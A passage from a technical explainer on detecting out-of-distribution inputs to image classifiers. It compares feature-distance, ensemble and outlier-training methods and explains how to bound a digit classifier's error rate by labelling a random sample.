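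The size of the reference set explains part of the instability. For the ImageNet networks, the main comparison used only about 1% of the training images. Using all of them raises the lowest nearest-neighbour result from 0.448 to 0.778. Scaling the features to equal length also removes most of the Mahalanobis distance's weakness, making its lowest result slightly better than CORE's. The evidence therefore favours testing a feature distance on the network in question over abandoning feature distances.

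CORE's residual direction was less useful than energy on the two CIFAR-100 networks, which had 512 and 640 features. Yang, Kim and Bahk suggest that smaller feature spaces give noisier directions. The digit classifier has 128 features, so the residual direction may help less there.

Earlier layers can reveal further differences. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) ran K-means separately on several layers of a network and recorded each image's sequence of clusters. In a hair-colour classifier, shifting images by up to 5% of their width and height changed about 19% of the cluster assignments but only about 9% of the predictions. Someone with a new dataset has no unshifted copies to compare against, so they can only check whether an image's sequence is rare in the training data.

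### Unusual, uncertain or unfamiliar?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that refining these scores will not solve the underlying problem. A feature distance measures whether an image is unusual to the network, and a logit-based score measures whether the network is uncertain between its classes. Neither measures whether the image came from a different source. For example, a network can learn to tell cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes a truck from a dog.

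A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those classes, but the features it produced for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. A LeNet-5 trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks.

Familiar data can also be mistaken for unfamiliar data. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network can reasonably be undecided about the label even when the photograph is familiar. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

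To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features already labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. Even with these labels, which a real detector would not have, the classifier fell more than 5 AUROC points short of perfect on the hardest dataset when it used features from DINOv2's largest network. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier might do better.

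They also used the unfamiliar images to choose the directions in feature space for the Mahalanobis distance. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, so many of the original errors came from irrelevant directions. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. A user who does not know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect cannot choose them reliably.

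Even a perfect model of the familiar data may not be the best way to detect unfamiliar data. In an example from the paper, a measurement is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for familiar data and 2 for unfamiliar data. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks values closer to 0 as more familiar, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking lower values as more familiar gives 0.921, although it describes the familiar data very badly. The best ranking depends on how likely a value is under both distributions, so it requires some assumption about the unfamiliar data.

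By this argument, a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot guarantee detection of unfamiliar inputs, but detection may still often succeed. The density score in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* separated unfamiliar images from digits almost perfectly in an MNIST network. CORE's residual direction, which uses no unfamiliar images for guidance, had a mean AUROC of 0.813 on its own. These results suggest that the features often contain useful information, though neither experiment tested letters on a digit classifier.

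The objection that the classifier gives uncertain outputs for some familiar images also matters less to someone deciding whether to accept a prediction. If a sloppy 4 could be a 9, it is sensible to have a person check it, even though it came from MNIST. Flagging it is a mistake only if the score is meant to identify the image's source.

### Disagreement between networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random weights and train separately. Each learns its own boundaries between the digits, so the networks may disagree where the training data did not determine the answer. Averaging their outputs can move an image out of a tight cluster even if every network is confident.

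For two classes, suppose one network gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and another gives 0.01 and 0.99. The average is 0.5 and 0.5. Two networks that both give 0.5 and 0.5 to an ambiguous digit have the same average, but they agree with each other. The following difference separates these cases:

disagreement = (entropy of the average output) − (average entropy of the outputs).

| Outputs of the two networks | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
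|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Five networks take about five times as long to train and to run as one. Training an ensemble of five digit classifiers would take less than half an hour, but the extra time is a much more serious obstacle for large networks.

The check fails when all the networks make the same mistake. Every network trained on the same digits will probably classify a z that looks like a 2 as a 2. Li and colleagues add that disagreement measures uncertainty about which network is right, which shrinks as familiar data are added, even though unfamiliar images remain just as unfamiliar. In their experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made the networks worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until their performance approached that of a single network.

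That experiment varied only the last layer's weights and kept the features fixed. Separately trained networks also differ in their features, so their disagreement may shrink more slowly. The experiment supports the theoretical concern but does not measure how quickly a deep ensemble would become less useful.

### Training on outliers

Outlier training, also called outlier exposure, changes the network's outputs directly. During training, the network receives ordinary labelled digits along with other images, such as photographs. It learns to classify the digits and to give the outliers equal probabilities for all ten classes. The total loss is

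(cross-entropy loss on digits) + α × (average of −log pᵢ over the ten classes, for outliers),

where α sets the weight of the outliers. For a flat output, the outlier term is log 10, or 2.30, which is its minimum. For an output with 0.991 on the digit 2 and 0.001 on each other digit, it is 6.22. Training therefore pulls confident outliers away from the corners.

Training with outliers adds the work of collecting and processing them, but the finished network runs as fast as before. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 256 outliers for every 128 familiar images. Outlier training improved detection on most datasets of new classes but not on MNIST, which looks very different from the photographs used as outliers.

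It also lowered accuracy on familiar images, and by more than 10% on new or damaged images of the trained classes. This is a serious drawback for same-class shift, because a digit classifier trained to give uncertain outputs on unusual images could start to misclassify unfamiliar handwriting that it previously classified correctly.

Adding an eleventh class for "not a digit" would avoid forcing every image into one of the ten digits, but it has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which were closer to the familiar classes. A digit classifier trained with skyscrapers as its "not a digit" examples would be unlikely to learn to reject letters.

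Training on letters is more promising, but the network cannot be undecided about an O and confident about a zero of the same shape. The letters used for training are also no longer a fair test of how the network treats unseen letters.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* proposed a training method that needs no outliers. While a network learns its classes, it also learns to predict DINOv2 features from which the differences between class averages have been removed. This encourages it to keep information that classification alone would discard. Averaged over eight training datasets, a Mahalanobis threshold that caught 95% of images from other sources wrongly flagged 13.9% of familiar images, compared with 25.5% after ordinary training. When the images to catch were held-out classes from the same source, the false-alarm rate fell from 70.1% to 59.1%, which is still far too high for routine use.

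### Control datasets

Letters are a useful control for a digit classifier because every tightly clustered letter is a false cluster member. In the 2025 experiment, 38.7% of letters clustered tightly. A further check is useful here only if it can separate these letters from tightly clustered digits. Its AUROC on all letters would be misleading because it would include letters that the softmax output already flags.

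A fair test is to set the check's threshold so that it flags 5% of held-out MNIST images from inside the tight clusters, then measure the percentage of tightly clustered letters flagged at the same threshold. If that were 60%, the share of letters among the accepted images would fall from about 30% to 15% in a stream with equal numbers of digits and letters.

The result should be broken down by character, because no check on the image alone can separate an O from an identical zero. A second control should contain digits in other handwriting that the classifier reads correctly. Without it, a check that rejected all unfamiliar handwriting would look excellent. At least one control, perhaps Kuzushiji-MNIST, should not be used to choose the check or its threshold, since directions that work for one kind of unfamiliar image may fail on another.

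### Labelling a sample

A control dataset measures false clustering on images the experimenter chose, but the new batch may contain other kinds of images, such as 6s scanned upside down. The most direct check is to draw images at random from the batch's tight clusters and find out their correct labels.

If 59 images drawn from the clusters contain no errors, the error rate inside the clusters is below 5% with 95% confidence. At an error rate of 5%, the chance of drawing 59 images without an error would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%, and at higher error rates it would be lower. The exact upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or 4.95%.

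This is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Gogulapati used to choose thresholds for accepting predictions. If the classifier mislabels k of n images, the bound is the error rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is 5%. The more errors there are, the larger the sample must be to give the same bound.

| Errors found | Images needed for a bound below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
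| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |

The 95% confidence holds only if the user chooses the sample size before seeing the results. A user who labels 59 images, finds an error and then continues to 93 gives the clusters a second chance to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

The sample must also be random, because the first 59 images may all come from one person with neat handwriting. If every tightly clustered image in the batch has the same chance of selection, the calculation needs no assumption about how the new data differ from MNIST. It applies only to images in that batch that fall inside the chosen radius.

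The labels have to come from someone who can find out what each character really is. A person who sees only an upside-down 6 may also call it a 9, so the labeler needs to see the original form. The labeler also needs a "not a digit" option, because someone who must choose a digit will probably label a z as a 2.

A small sample can contain an error even when the clusters are fairly reliable. At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 59 images contains at least one error about 70% of the time. At the 0.16% error rate in the MNIST training clusters, this happens about 9% of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1% requires 299 images without an error.

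A user who tests several clusters or radii needs the Bonferroni correction, as in shift detection. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% in all ten digit clusters, the user needs to check 104 images from each cluster, or 1,040 in total, and find no errors.

Gogulapati applied the same correction to 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. With 1,000 labelled images, the chosen cut-off on the top probability accepted 845, of which the classifier got 15 wrong, giving an upper bound of 4.04% on the error rate. On the separate test set, it accepted 84.8% of images with an error rate of 2.06%. With only 250 labelled images, a cut-off on the top probability could still meet the 5% target, but no cut-off on feature distance could. These bounds apply to new images from the same source as the labelled ones, so a user with images from a different source would need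 to label a sample of those.
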